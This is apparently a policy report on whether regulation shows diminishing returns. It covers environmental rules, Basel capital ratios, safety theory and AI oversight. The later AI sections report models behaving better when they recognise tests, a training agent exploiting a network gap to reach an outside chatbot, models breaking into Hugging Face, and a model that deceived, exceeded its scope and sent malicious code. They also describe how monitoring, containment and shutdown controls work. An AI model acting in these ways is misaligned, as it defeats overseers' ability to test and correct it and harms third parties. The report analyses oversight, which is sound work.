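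Administrative capacity grew much less, and in some places it shrank. After repeated budget cuts and years of added duties, England's Environment Agency decided in 2021 to ignore pollution incidents it judged to have little or no impact. Its officers objected that they usually couldn't tell how serious an incident was without visiting the site.

Limberg, Steinebach and colleagues (2020), in *The more the better?*, tested whether such overload affects results by comparing environmental rules with environmental quality in 13 European countries from 1980 to 2010. Both had increased nearly everywhere, and once the researchers accounted for that shared trend, more rules were no longer linked to a cleaner environment. When they added measures of administrative capacity, they found that additional rules went with better results where capacity was high enough, but made no clear difference where it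 was low.

This is some of the most direct evidence that the return on rules can fall. It fits the economists' version of diminishing returns better than Tainter's, because administrative capacity is an input that stays fixed as rules are added. Limberg and colleagues don't make this comparison, but their results suggest that a government could get more from its existing rules by hiring people to apply them.

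Limberg and colleagues could not identify the point at which one more rule does harm. Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues later compared the size of each country's policy grid with an index of its administrative capacity, and found that extra policies became largely ineffective once the gap between the two reached about one on their scale. Italy's average gap was about two in both environmental and social policy, the largest of the 21 countries they studied. Their index combines measures as different as tax revenue, merit-based hiring and the quality of official statistics, so an agency can't use this threshold to work out how many inspectors it needs.

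The gap between the number of policies and the capacity to carry them out was smaller where policymakers were also accountable for carrying them out and had to pay for it, and where the officials who applied policies could influence them before they were adopted. In Denmark, for example, the association of local governments negotiates with the central government over money. Closer ties of this kind were associated with both fewer policies and more capacity in social policy, but mainly with more capacity in environmental policy.

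Adam and colleagues reject large-scale deregulation because accumulated policies have brought cleaner rivers, better public health and stronger individual rights. They would rather strengthen the institutions that have to apply, debate and evaluate them. Ruhl and Ruhl worry more about the growth of law itself, though they also regard law as essential. The better remedy depends on why a particular set of rules is failing, since more inspectors will help if good rules go unenforced but not if the rules are badly designed.

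### Counting restrictions and pages

*The Cumulative Cost of Regulations* (2016), by Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto, contains the best-known estimate of the total cost of American regulation. They published it with the Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours lighter regulation. Their data came from software that counts words such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited" in federal regulations and estimates which industries each passage affects. They used these counts to fit a model of economic growth to 22 industries from 1977 to 2012. In the model, complying with rules distorts the investments that lead to innovation.

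Coffey and colleagues estimated that regulation had slowed economic growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year. They calculated that if the government had kept regulation at its 1980 level, the economy would have been roughly a quarter larger in 2012, a difference of about $4 trillion.

Critics object that this method measures the volume of regulation and leaves out most of its benefits. A "must" about how to format a form counts as much as a "must" that keeps poison out of drinking water. National income also leaves out much of what people gain from cleaner air or fewer deaths at work. The estimate is therefore a gross cost, which a society might reasonably accept. In 2018, the economists Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok used the same database and found little sign that federal regulation explained the long decline in the rate at which Americans start businesses.

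To show diminishing returns, one would have to know whether later restrictions achieved less than earlier ones for the same cost. Even a correct estimate of the total cost wouldn't establish that.

Page counts have the same problem, and they can even rise when a rule becomes less restrictive. For example, a regulator might ban a chemical in one sentence. If scientists later find three safe uses for it, the regulator might add twelve pages explaining when companies may use it. The text would be much longer, but companies would have more freedom and the public would be just as safe.

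The average European Union legal act grew from about 1,000 words in the early 1990s to more than 4,000 in 2021. The EU may now be regulating finer details for smaller gains, as Tainter would expect. It may also have taken on harder subjects, in which case the curve of returns has shifted, or put into one act what used to take several. Word counts can't distinguish between these explanations, and nobody can judge the EU's AI Act by its length either. Some banking regulators have argued that short rules work better than long ones, which can only be tested with evidence of how the rules perform.

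### When the same work costs more

Spending on law can also rise for a reason unrelated to complexity, which the economist William Baumol called the "cost disease". Suppose a factory worker and a safety inspector each earn $50,000 a year, and the inspector finds ten violations a year, so each one costs the agency $5,000 to find. Over the next thirty years, new machines double what the factory worker produces, and wages double with it. The inspector still finds ten violations a year, but the agency has to pay $100,000 to stop the inspector from leaving for the factory, so each violation now costs $10,000 to find.

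The inspector is as effective as before, and the agency has added no rules or departments. Inspection costs more only because other work has become more productive. Simplifying the agency wouldn't fix this, but a tool that helped inspectors find more violations would. Society can also afford the higher price more easily than it might seem, because the same rise in productivity has made people richer.

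An auditor can partly separate the two causes by counting hours instead of dollars. If each violation takes as many hours to find as before, wages explain the higher cost. If it takes more hours, violations may have become harder to find, or the agency may have become less efficient.

Baumol counted legal services among the affected industries because American lawyers' fees rose about 1.5% a year faster than other prices between 1986 and 2008, or nearly 40% in total after inflation. Abramowicz, in *Law's Cost Disease*, thinks other scholars agreed with Baumol too quickly, because lawyers' work may also have improved in ways that hourly fees don't reflect. The number of lawsuits isn't a simple measure of what lawyers achieve either. A country may have few lawsuits over contracts because lawyers write clear ones, or because people who are cheated can't afford to sue.

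Abramowicz considers the decline in trials the strongest evidence for the cost disease. When going to court becomes more expensive, more people settle. Abramowicz acknowledges that the decline isn't proof, because trials may have declined for other reasons.

The cost disease also weakens some of Tainter's evidence. Health care and education are standard examples, because doctors and teachers can't easily treat or teach many more people an hour. Part of the rise in American health spending that Tainter attributed to falling returns may therefore reflect rising wages in the rest of the economy.

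If AI made lawyers much more productive, legal work could become cheaper. Abramowicz suggests that more people could then afford to go to court, and that lawmakers might replace some simple, rigid rules with standards that take more account of each case. The legal system could become more complex as a result.

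## When simple rules work better and when they fail

Some of the best evidence on whether short rules work better than long ones comes from banking, because the financial crisis of 2007–2009 tested similar rules on many banks at once. In *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, and Vasileios Madouros, an economist there, argued that bank regulation had become too detailed to work well. The title refers to dogs that catch frisbees without knowing any physics, by running so that they keep the frisbee at about the same angle in their view.

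### The case for a single ratio

Most large economies base their bank rules on the Basel accords, a series of international agreements. The accords require banks to fund part of their assets with capital, mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. The 1988 accord was 30 pages long and had five risk weights, which set how much capital a bank needed for each type of asset. The 2004 version was 347 pages long and let large banks estimate risks with their own models. The 2010 version was 616 pages long.

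Page counts are weak evidence of complexity, but Haldane and Madouros also counted parameters, the numbers a bank must estimate or look up to apply the rules. They thought a large bank might need several million. A typical model of borrowers' default risk drew on only 20 to 30 years of data, barely one cycle of boom and crisis.

Haldane and Madouros tested whether the added detail of risk weights helped to distinguish the banks that failed in the financial crisis from those that survived. They compared two measures of health before the crisis for about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. The leverage ratio divides a bank's capital by all its assets, while the risk-weighted ratio counts safer assets at less than their full value. During the crisis, 37 of the banks failed, meaning that they entered an official winding-up process or needed government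 intervention. The failed banks' leverage ratios were on average 1.2 percentage points lower than the surviving banks', but there was no statistically significant difference in their risk-weighted ratios.

In *Taking uncertainty seriously*, Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021) got a similar result with 116 banks, 42 of which failed. A leverage ratio below 4.15% picked out 74% of the failures but also flagged 35% of the survivors.

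Haldane and Madouros explained the result by overfitting. A model with many adjustable numbers can match past data very closely by treating accidents as patterns, and it then predicts badly. Aikman and colleagues split a model's prediction error into three parts:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is error from a model being too crude, variance is how much its predictions depend on the particular sample used to fit it, and noise is what no model can predict. Simple rules usually have more bias but less variance than detailed models. Variance shrinks as data accumulate, so a detailed model may predict better once there is enough data.

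Aikman and colleagues illustrate this with curves fitted to 30 noisy readings of London's temperature over a year. The true curve is a cubic. A quadratic is too simple to match the true curve, but it predicted the temperature better than a tenth-degree polynomial, which was flexible enough to match the true curve exactly.

Haldane and Madouros found the same effect in data on American banks. They built a model to predict failures from five measures: capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. When they fitted it to samples of 100 banks, it did worse than assuming every bank was equally likely to fail. With 1,000 banks, it beat that assumption but still did worse than a model that used liquidity alone.

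Aikman and colleagues also simulated how much capital a bank would hold against loans to companies, using default rates from 1920 to 2011. When the bank set its capital with a model fitted to the previous five years, losses exceeded its capital about once a century, although the regulatory target was once in a thousand years. The model required too little capital after long calm periods, when the last crisis had dropped out of its data. Two simpler rules with fixed risk weights never left the bank short of capital, but they required about 50% more than the model. One of them still did better than the model when scaled to require the same amount on average. The model left the bank short less often than the simpler rules only for the riskiest loans, where it required two to three times as much capital.

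The simulation is better evidence for overfitting than the crisis is. Aikman and colleagues point out that the banks' risk-weighted ratios for 2006 still followed the 1988 accord, which had only a few fixed weights. Overfitting probably explains little of why these ratios predicted so badly, since they were fairly simple themselves. Banks also had almost two decades to learn how to exploit the accord's rules.

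### Why regulators kept both ratios

A bank can exploit either ratio if regulators use it alone. *Simplifying Basel III* (Casellina, Castrén and colleagues, 2026) gives illustrative figures for both rules. The leverage rule requires capital worth 3% of all assets. The risk-weighted rule requires 12% of risk-weighted assets, where safe assets count for nothing and risky ones for half their value. For a bank with $100 billion in assets, the capital requirements are as follows.

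| Risky assets | Capital under the leverage rule | Capital under the risk-weighted rule | Capital under both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $3 billion | $0.6 billion | $3 billion |
| $50 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| $80 billion | $3 billion | $4.8 billion | $4.8 billion |

If only the leverage rule applied, the bank could swap safe assets for risky ones without adding capital. If only the risk-weighted rule applied, it could buy $90 billion of assets that regulators class as safe and hold $0.6 billion of capital. A 1% loss on those assets would then bankrupt it.

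Evidence from the United States suggests that such gaming matters. Regulators there already limited leverage before the crisis. Haldane and Madouros found that among about 8,500 American banks, most of them small, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure but the leverage ratio did not. This fits Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less informative once people have a reason to manipulate it. Another possible explanation is that risk weights work better for small banks because their business is easier to assess.

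Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021), in *The more the merrier?*, tested the ratios in combination on 76 large banks. They treated a bank as likely to fail if it fell below any one of three limits, on leverage, risk-weighted capital and stable funding. When the target was to catch fewer than 80% of failures, the leverage ratio alone did as well as all three. Above 80%, the combination gave fewer false alarms and allowed looser limits. To catch 85% of failures, the leverage limit had to be 5% on its own but only 4.15% in the combination. The extra rules therefore helped only in catching the last and hardest failures, which may matter most when a single large bank can damage a whole economy.

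Buckmann and colleagues found the same reversal among large banks in North America, where the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better than leverage did. They warn that other differences between regions could explain it.

Long rules don't prevent gaming either. *Simple rules for a complex regulatory world*, an essay from the Mercatus Center, argues that complexity gives banks more ways around the rules and regulators more chances to make mistakes.

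Aikman and colleagues found that a simple floor can correct much of what goes wrong with a detailed model. In their simulation, they stopped the bank's model from assuming a default rate below half the historical average. With this floor, the bank never ran short of capital except on the riskiest loans, and it generally needed less capital than under the fixed weights.

Haldane and Madouros wanted the leverage ratio to be the main limit on the largest banks, or at least to count equally with the risk-weighted ratio. American regulators have kept it secondary. In November 2025 they revised their leverage rule so that it would serve as a backstop, according to Orrick's *Prudential regulators finalize rule modifying enhanced supplementary leverage ratio standards* (2025).

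Anyone who uses several rules has to keep track of how they interact. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026) describes a failure to do this. In 2019 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee raised the normal level of one capital buffer and offset the increase elsewhere in the risk-weighted rules. The leverage rules had their own version of the buffer, but the Committee didn't offset the increase there, so the leverage rules became stricter by accident. The Bank now plans to remove the leverage version.

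Casellina and colleagues recommend mapping these interactions before removing any rule. They studied 87 of the largest European banks, which face two capital rules and two liquidity rules. Moderately tightening one liquidity rule would make the other redundant for every bank in the sample. Regulators might then drop the redundant rule with little loss, though banks could change their balance sheets once it was gone.

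### Ashby's case for variety

The best-known argument for complex control comes from cybernetics, the study of how machines, animals and organizations regulate themselves. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, set out the law of requisite variety, which holds that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it must counter. Variety means the number of distinct possibilities:

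variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances ÷ variety of responses

Suppose 64 different faults can occur in a system and its operators have eight possible responses. The law assumes that the same response to two different faults leads to different outcomes. Each response can therefore produce a particular outcome, such as normal running, for at most one fault, so eight responses can produce it for at most eight faults. Across all 64 faults, there will be at least eight different outcomes. To get normal running every time, the operators would need 64 responses.

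Eight outcomes is only the minimum, and operators who can't tell the faults apart or who choose the wrong response will get more. The law also doesn't measure how bad the outcomes are, so all eight might be harmless or one might be a disaster.

Operators can instead reduce the number of disturbances that reach them. If a better design eliminates 56 of the 64 faults, eight responses may be enough to keep the system running normally. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a web page on Ashby's principle, adds a term for buffering, which absorbs disturbances passively. The page measures variety in logarithms, so dividing the number of faults by the number of responses becomes subtraction. Without the redesign, the faults have a variety of 6 bits (2⁶ = 64) and the responses 3 bits, which leaves 3 bits, or eight outcomes. Buffering worth 1 bit would halve that to four.

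The assumption behind the law often fails. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium whose only two actions are to move randomly more often or less often. It still finds food and avoids many kinds of poison, because moving away works against all of them. Similarly, switching off a machine can stop a fire, a leak or a jam. A regulator with one broad power may need few others, although switching off the machine also stops its useful work.

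A regulator can satisfy Ashby's law without having many departments. One inspector with wide powers can have more responses available than a large agency that must follow a fixed procedure. The law supports adding complexity in Tainter's sense only where the extra responses require new specialists or new ways of organizing them.

### Safeguards that cause accidents

Adding responses can create new disturbances, as the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of nuclear plants, chemical works, ships and other risky systems. Each new safety device adds parts that can fail and interact with the rest. Perrow was most worried about systems whose parts interact in ways that nobody planned or can easily see, and which are tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads quickly to the next and leaves little time to step in. He thought serious accidents were bound to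 happen in such systems eventually, however carefully people ran them.

One of Perrow's cases is the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where some of the fuel melted in 1966. A piece of metal had broken loose and blocked the flow of coolant. The metal came from a lining the designers had added late in the project as an extra safety measure.

Perrow also saw a conflict in how people should manage these systems. Unexpected interactions require staff on the spot who can use their own judgement, while tight coupling requires strict central control so that everyone reacts quickly and in the same way. He doubted that an organization could do both.

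In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organizations that seemed to do dangerous work with few serious accidents, which researchers call high-reliability organizations. On American aircraft carriers, they found a strict hierarchy that loosened during busy flight operations, when decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Crews trained constantly, several people watched for the same hazards, and officers rewarded sailors for reporting their own mistakes.

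The Berkeley group's findings show that complex safety systems can work well for long periods. But the group chose organizations with good records, much as Tainter mainly chose societies that had collapsed, so the studies can't show how often the same practices fail elsewhere. Carrier crews also launch and land aircraft many times a day and learn quickly from small errors, while people who guard against a disaster that has never happened get no such practice.

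The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. Although the absence of any accidental nuclear explosion seems to favour the Berkeley group, Sagan found many close calls that fitted Perrow's theory better. For example, the US Air Force kept a bomber flying near a missile-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, partly so that its crew could report whether a loss of contact meant an attack or a breakdown. In January 1968 the bomber crashed near the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off but did not set off a nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion could have cut off the radar and looked like the kind of attack that the flight was supposed to rule out.

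An extra safeguard is most useful when it fails for different reasons from the others. Suppose one test misses 100 of 1,000 dangerous faults, and a second test also misses one in ten. If the tests fail independently, about ten faults get past both. If both rely on the same faulty sensor, all 100 may get past, and the second test has added cost and perhaps false confidence. People can also make safeguards less independent, such as when two inspectors each check less carefully because the other is there.

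### Four questions to ask about a rule

Ashby's law, the evidence from banks and the studies of accidents suggest four questions for anyone choosing between a simple rule and a detailed one. This combination is the report's own and isn't proposed in any of the sources above.

1. How much relevant data does the rule-maker have? With few past failures to learn from, a simple rule is likely to predict better.
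2. How easily can people game the rule? If they can meet it while staying just as dangerous, it needs a second measure that is hard to game in the same way.
3. How varied are the threats? Varied threats call for varied responses, unless one broad response works against them all or someone can reduce the threats at their source.
4. Would an added safeguard fail independently of the existing ones? If not, it may add little protection, and it may bring new ways to fail.

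A compute threshold is a simple AI rule that applies extra duties to any model whose training used more than a set number of operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can estimate the number for a typical language model by multiplying its parameter count by the number of training tokens (short pieces of text), then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, just under the threshold, and 1.2 × 10²⁵ to train on 20 trillion, which is over it.

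The lack of data favours a simple rule, such as a threshold on the number of operations used to train a model. Very few AI systems have caused large-scale harm, so nobody could reliably fit a formula with dozens of measures to predict which models will. But the lack of data also makes it hard to justify any particular threshold. Better training methods also let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations, so a threshold that nobody updates will gradually miss more of the models it was meant to cover.

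A compute threshold is also fairly easy to game. The developer in the example could stay below it by training the model on slightly less text. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, or let a model do more computing each time it answers a question, which a count of training operations may leave out. The threshold does little about varied threats because it only sorts models into two groups. It works better for deciding which models need a closer look than for deciding which are safe.

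The main strength of a rule based on training compute is that regulators can check it using evidence that doesn't depend on how a model behaves, such as chips, electricity use and cloud-computing bills. A model that hid its abilities during testing would still have used the same computing power in training. Much of this advantage disappears if the regulator has to rely on the developer for both the compute figure and the test results.

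A safety case, at the other extreme, is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. British regulators already require safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. An AI developer might argue that its model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, and support this with separate claims about what information the model contains, how well its filters work and how quickly staff would notice misuse.

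This format suits varied threats, because each case can deal with the dangers of one model. But it needs a lot of evidence. If an argument depends on five independent claims that are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%. Even the 95% may be mostly guesswork, because there is so little experience of serious AI accidents.

Developers can game safety cases because they usually write the argument and choose the evidence. Safety cases can also fail when nobody intends to deceive. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and missed serious dangers in the design. Its writers had largely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they had treated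 the work as paperwork.

The hardest question for an AI safety case is whether its pieces of evidence are independent. A developer may show that each of several layers of protection works in tests. But if the model can recognize when it is being tested and behaves better then, all of those results may be wrong for the same reason. Another layer of protection would help less than evidence from a different source, such as records of how people have used the model. Reviewers could also set a minimum risk estimate, as banking regulators do, and reject anything lower until the developer has enough real-world data to support it.

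## Whether AI oversight is getting costlier for each gain in safety

Governments and AI companies spend more on oversight than they did when ChatGPT came out in 2022, but that doesn't prove that each extra dollar achieves less. To test that, researchers would need to know what the overseers spent, how much harm they prevented and how difficult their task was. Budgets and staff numbers are partly public. Researchers can't observe harm that didn't happen, so they have to estimate it from measures such as the number of faults inspectors find. People often leave out the difficulty of the task, which can reverse the conclusion they would draw from the other two.

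### Two inspectorates with the same budget

In a hypothetical case, two agencies each inspect one machine. Without inspection, each machine would do $100 million of harm in its first year, and every $1 million spent on inspection halves the remaining harm. Each agency has an annual budget that starts at $1 million and grows by $1 million a year. The first machine stays the same, while the second doubles in power every year, as does the harm it would do without inspection.

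In year *t*, the remaining harm from the first machine is 100 × (½)^*t* million dollars. The remaining harm from the second is 100 × 2^(*t*−1) × (½)^*t* million dollars, which is always 50 million.

| Year | Budget of each inspectorate | Remaining harm, unchanged machine | Harm prevented by its last $1 million | Remaining harm, growing machine | Harm prevented by its last $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
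| 1 | $1 million | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| 2 | $2 million | $25 million | $25 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| 3 | $3 million | $12.5 million | $12.5 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| 4 | $4 million | $6.3 million | $6.3 million | $50 million | $50 million |

Cutting $1 million from the first inspectorate in the fourth year would cause about $6 million of extra harm, while the same cut at the second would cause $50 million. An auditor who has to make one of these cuts should therefore choose the first. But an auditor who sees only budgets and accidents will praise the first inspectorate and criticize the second, because the second's budget has quadrupled without any fall in harm.

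Only the first inspectorate shows diminishing returns from year to year. The second's returns fall within each year. In year 4, for example, its first million dollars prevents $400 million of harm and its fourth prevents $50 million. But the danger grows each year, which raises the return on every million by enough to offset the decline from spending more. Tainter would probably still count this as a falling return, as he did with the administrators who only kept a population as well fed as before.

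The example assumes that inspection works as well on a powerful machine as on a weak one, which favours the second inspectorate. AI models may be getting harder to inspect as well as more powerful. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, cites research in which advanced models detected with up to 80% accuracy that they were being evaluated, and notes that such models adjust their behaviour.

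Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves in half of the tests that it mistakes for real work, and never in a test that it recognizes. If it recognizes none of them, five independent tests are enough for a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If it recognizes four out of five, it misbehaves in only one test in ten, and testers who are just as skilled as before need 29 tests for the same confidence, almost six times as many. If the model recognizes every test, no number of tests will catch it.

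### Staff and budgets

The European Union's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, has the best public record of staff numbers. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024), a member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 people, about 30 of them working on the Act, and wanted more than 200. By 2026 the Office had more than 140, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

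Other staff counts differ. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people in July. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 people in that unit and the compliance unit together, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports a plan to add 53 staff, some of whom would run a scheme for trying out AI systems under supervision.

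The Office's staff has grown by about two-thirds since late 2024, but its work has grown too. In August 2026 it gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and fine companies (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). A month earlier, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. If the Office uses its new powers, a later auditor might credit the new recruits with a gain that came mainly from better access to documents and models.

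Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The target may be sensible, but nobody knows what the last 60 supervisors would find that the first 100 had missed.

Britain's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, started in 2023 with £100 million for two years, according to Chatham House. Its American counterpart started that year with $10 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *EU AI Office*. These are starting budgets, so they can't show a trend. The British institute also has no power to demand a model, require changes to it or stop its release. Companies give it access voluntarily and can stop at any time, as Rost points out, so more money would pay for more testers but wouldn't give it the right to see a model.

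### Longer tests and longer reports

Evaluators also face rising costs for each test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, rates a model partly by the length of the tasks it can complete. It measures length by how long skilled people take, so somebody has to recruit and pay people to attempt the tasks. For HCAST, a set of tasks published in 2025, METR collected 563 of these attempts, called human baselines, which took more than 1,500 hours in total, or just under three hours each. Its RE-Bench tests of research engineering (2024) used 71 attempts of eight hours each.

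METR estimated in 2025 that the length of task a leading model could complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling about every seven months. A test that every model passes can't show which is most capable, so evaluators need longer tasks as models improve. If three people try each task at $100 an hour, human baselines cost $300 for a one-hour task and $48,000 for one that takes four working weeks.

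This increase comes from the models, because evaluators have to buy baselines for harder tasks as models become more capable. Diminishing returns appear when evaluators pay more people to attempt the same task. The typical error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so going from one person to four halves the error, and halving it again takes 16. Evaluators can save money by estimating how long a task would take a person, as METR has done for some tasks, but these estimates are less accurate than baselines.

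The safety reports that companies publish with their models, known as system cards, have also grown. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 was about 40 pages, and its report on the Claude 4 models three months later was 120. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report when it argued that it had no need to slow down. A risk report is a different kind of document, so its length isn't directly comparable with those of the system cards.

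Page counts are as weak a measure here as they are for laws, since a report may grow only because the model did more things that needed explaining. Reading time is easier to estimate. An official who reads a page every two minutes needs over six hours for 186 pages, and several companies release several models a year.

### Duties that arrived before the standards

Hadfield reports that US state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 bills to regulate AI by mid-2025. Many dealt with biased algorithms, and others with copyright, deepfakes or loss of control. The number of bills introduced shows how much attention legislators paid to AI, but not how many rules regulators have to enforce.

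The EU's AI Act is a better case, because it became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its most detailed duties are for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help choose job applicants. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

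When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it made the new dates depend on whether technical standards and the arrangements for checking compliance were ready, according to Lawfare. The Act requires, for example, that people be able to oversee a high-risk system, but a company needs a standard to know what would satisfy that duty. The European standards bodies had repeatedly missed their deadlines. National governments were late too. Rost reports that only three of the 27 member states had named both of their required authorities by early 2025. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission who their single point of contact would be, 高 notes.

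The delay shows a coordination problem. A high-risk duty works only when lawmakers, standards bodies, testing organizations and national authorities have all done their part. If each of the four has an 80% chance of being ready on time, independently of the others, the chance that all are ready is 41%. The delay doesn't show diminishing returns, because a rule that doesn't yet apply has no return to measure. But it fits Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues' finding that policies achieve little once they exceed the capacity to apply them.

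Some simpler duties did start in August 2026. Chatbots must now tell people that they are talking to an AI, which companies can arrange without waiting for an elaborate standard. This contrast suggests that the other rules were postponed because they were difficult, but that isn't the only possible reason. Chatham House thinks Europe has been retreating from AI regulation because of pressure from industry, fear of an American backlash and worry about growth. Late standards may have given politicians a good reason for a delay they already wanted.

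### What OpenAI added in 2026

The clearest recent figures from inside a company come from OpenAI. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and expanded its monitoring. It announced the changes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). Automated monitors read the models' written reasoning and pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can call in staff. The Next Web reports that, according to OpenAI, the monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covered.

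The 20% is an average cost. OpenAI used to monitor only its highest-risk work this way, and it now monitors all training and evaluation in which models at or above a certain level of capability use tools. If it chose the riskiest work well, an hour of monitoring the rest should catch less, which would be diminishing returns. But the models became more dangerous during the same months, so an hour of monitoring ordinary work in August may have been worth more than an hour of monitoring risky work a year earlier. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quotes OpenAI giving the second explanation, that the risks of developing and testing models grow as the models become more capable.

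The total computing used for monitoring can also increase a lot while the percentage stays constant. If OpenAI monitors ten times as much computing next year at the same 20%, it will use ten times as much computing on monitoring, but the same amount per unit of work.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's whole system for overseeing its models. A model moves from research to use by employees and then to public release, and it needs a safety review before each move. OpenAI relies on four kinds of protection: training the model to behave as intended, containing it by limiting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. During research it relies mostly on containment and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust the model's training to prevent harm. Containment offers less protection once employees use the model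 outside the sealed research systems, because it can then reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code.

In one incident, the slow response after detection limited what the other layers could achieve. On September 20, an agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to a detailed summary in Japanese, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. Staff stopped the run about two and a half hours after that. A better detector could have saved at most 15 minutes, so a faster decision and shutdown could have saved much more time.

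OpenAI has since built a central control system that can cut off models' output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. It also added two independent barriers to internet access. The control system makes the company's oversight more complex in Tainter's sense, because it is a new part that constrains all the others. It probably also brings a high return, because it removes a delay that limited the value of OpenAI's existing monitors. But a person must still decide to give the order, and the 35 seconds don't include the time that takes.

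OpenAI expects to add more. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any training run of this kind with their most advanced models. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, partly because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

### A release that failed its tests

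The value of a safety check is easiest to see when it changes a decision. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that it was also more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do.

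As a result, OpenAI lost a product shortly before its developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. A company that ran tests only for show would probably not have accepted those losses. But some of the safety benefit may disappear if those users moved to a model that was no safer.

The case shows that the tests as a whole were useful, but not how much the last one added. Suppose three tests had each given the model a failing score. OpenAI could have dropped any one of them and still have cancelled the release, so each would have had a marginal value of zero in this case, even though the three together stopped a bad model. A rule of cutting every test with no marginal value would therefore have removed all three.

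Cancelled releases are also a poor measure of trends. If companies cancel more releases next year, the cause may be worse models, stricter standards or better tests. OpenAI had tightened its requirements after July, so the same model might have passed in June. If so, the stricter standard is why the model failed, and it brought a high return soon after OpenAI introduced it.

Jackson approves of the decision but objects that OpenAI made it alone, when its rivals might rush out their own models. He also points to a test by Britain's AI Security Institute of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model that OpenAI had already released. In simulations, the model created fake identities and sent malicious code to software projects, and it made such unsanctioned attacks more often than OpenAI's previous models. The institute could publish this result but had no power to take the model off the market.

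### How small the overseers are

Public spending on oversight is tiny compared with spending on AI. Chatham House cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud-computing companies will spend $527 billion on capital investment in 2026. The British institute's first budget was roughly $65 million a year, or about one dollar for every $8,000 of that investment. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce the AI Act, which would equal about 0.2% of that investment even if the EU spent it all in one year.

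The ratio doesn't show that public oversight is still at an early stage where each extra dollar achieves a lot. Much of the $527 billion pays for data centres, and a second data centre running the same model doesn't require a second evaluation of the model. The ratio also leaves out what companies spend on their own safety work, which may be far larger. At OpenAI's 20%, monitoring $1 billion worth of computing would cost $200 million, more than the British institute got for its first two years. Extra money can also achieve little at a small institution if it has run out of something else, such as access.

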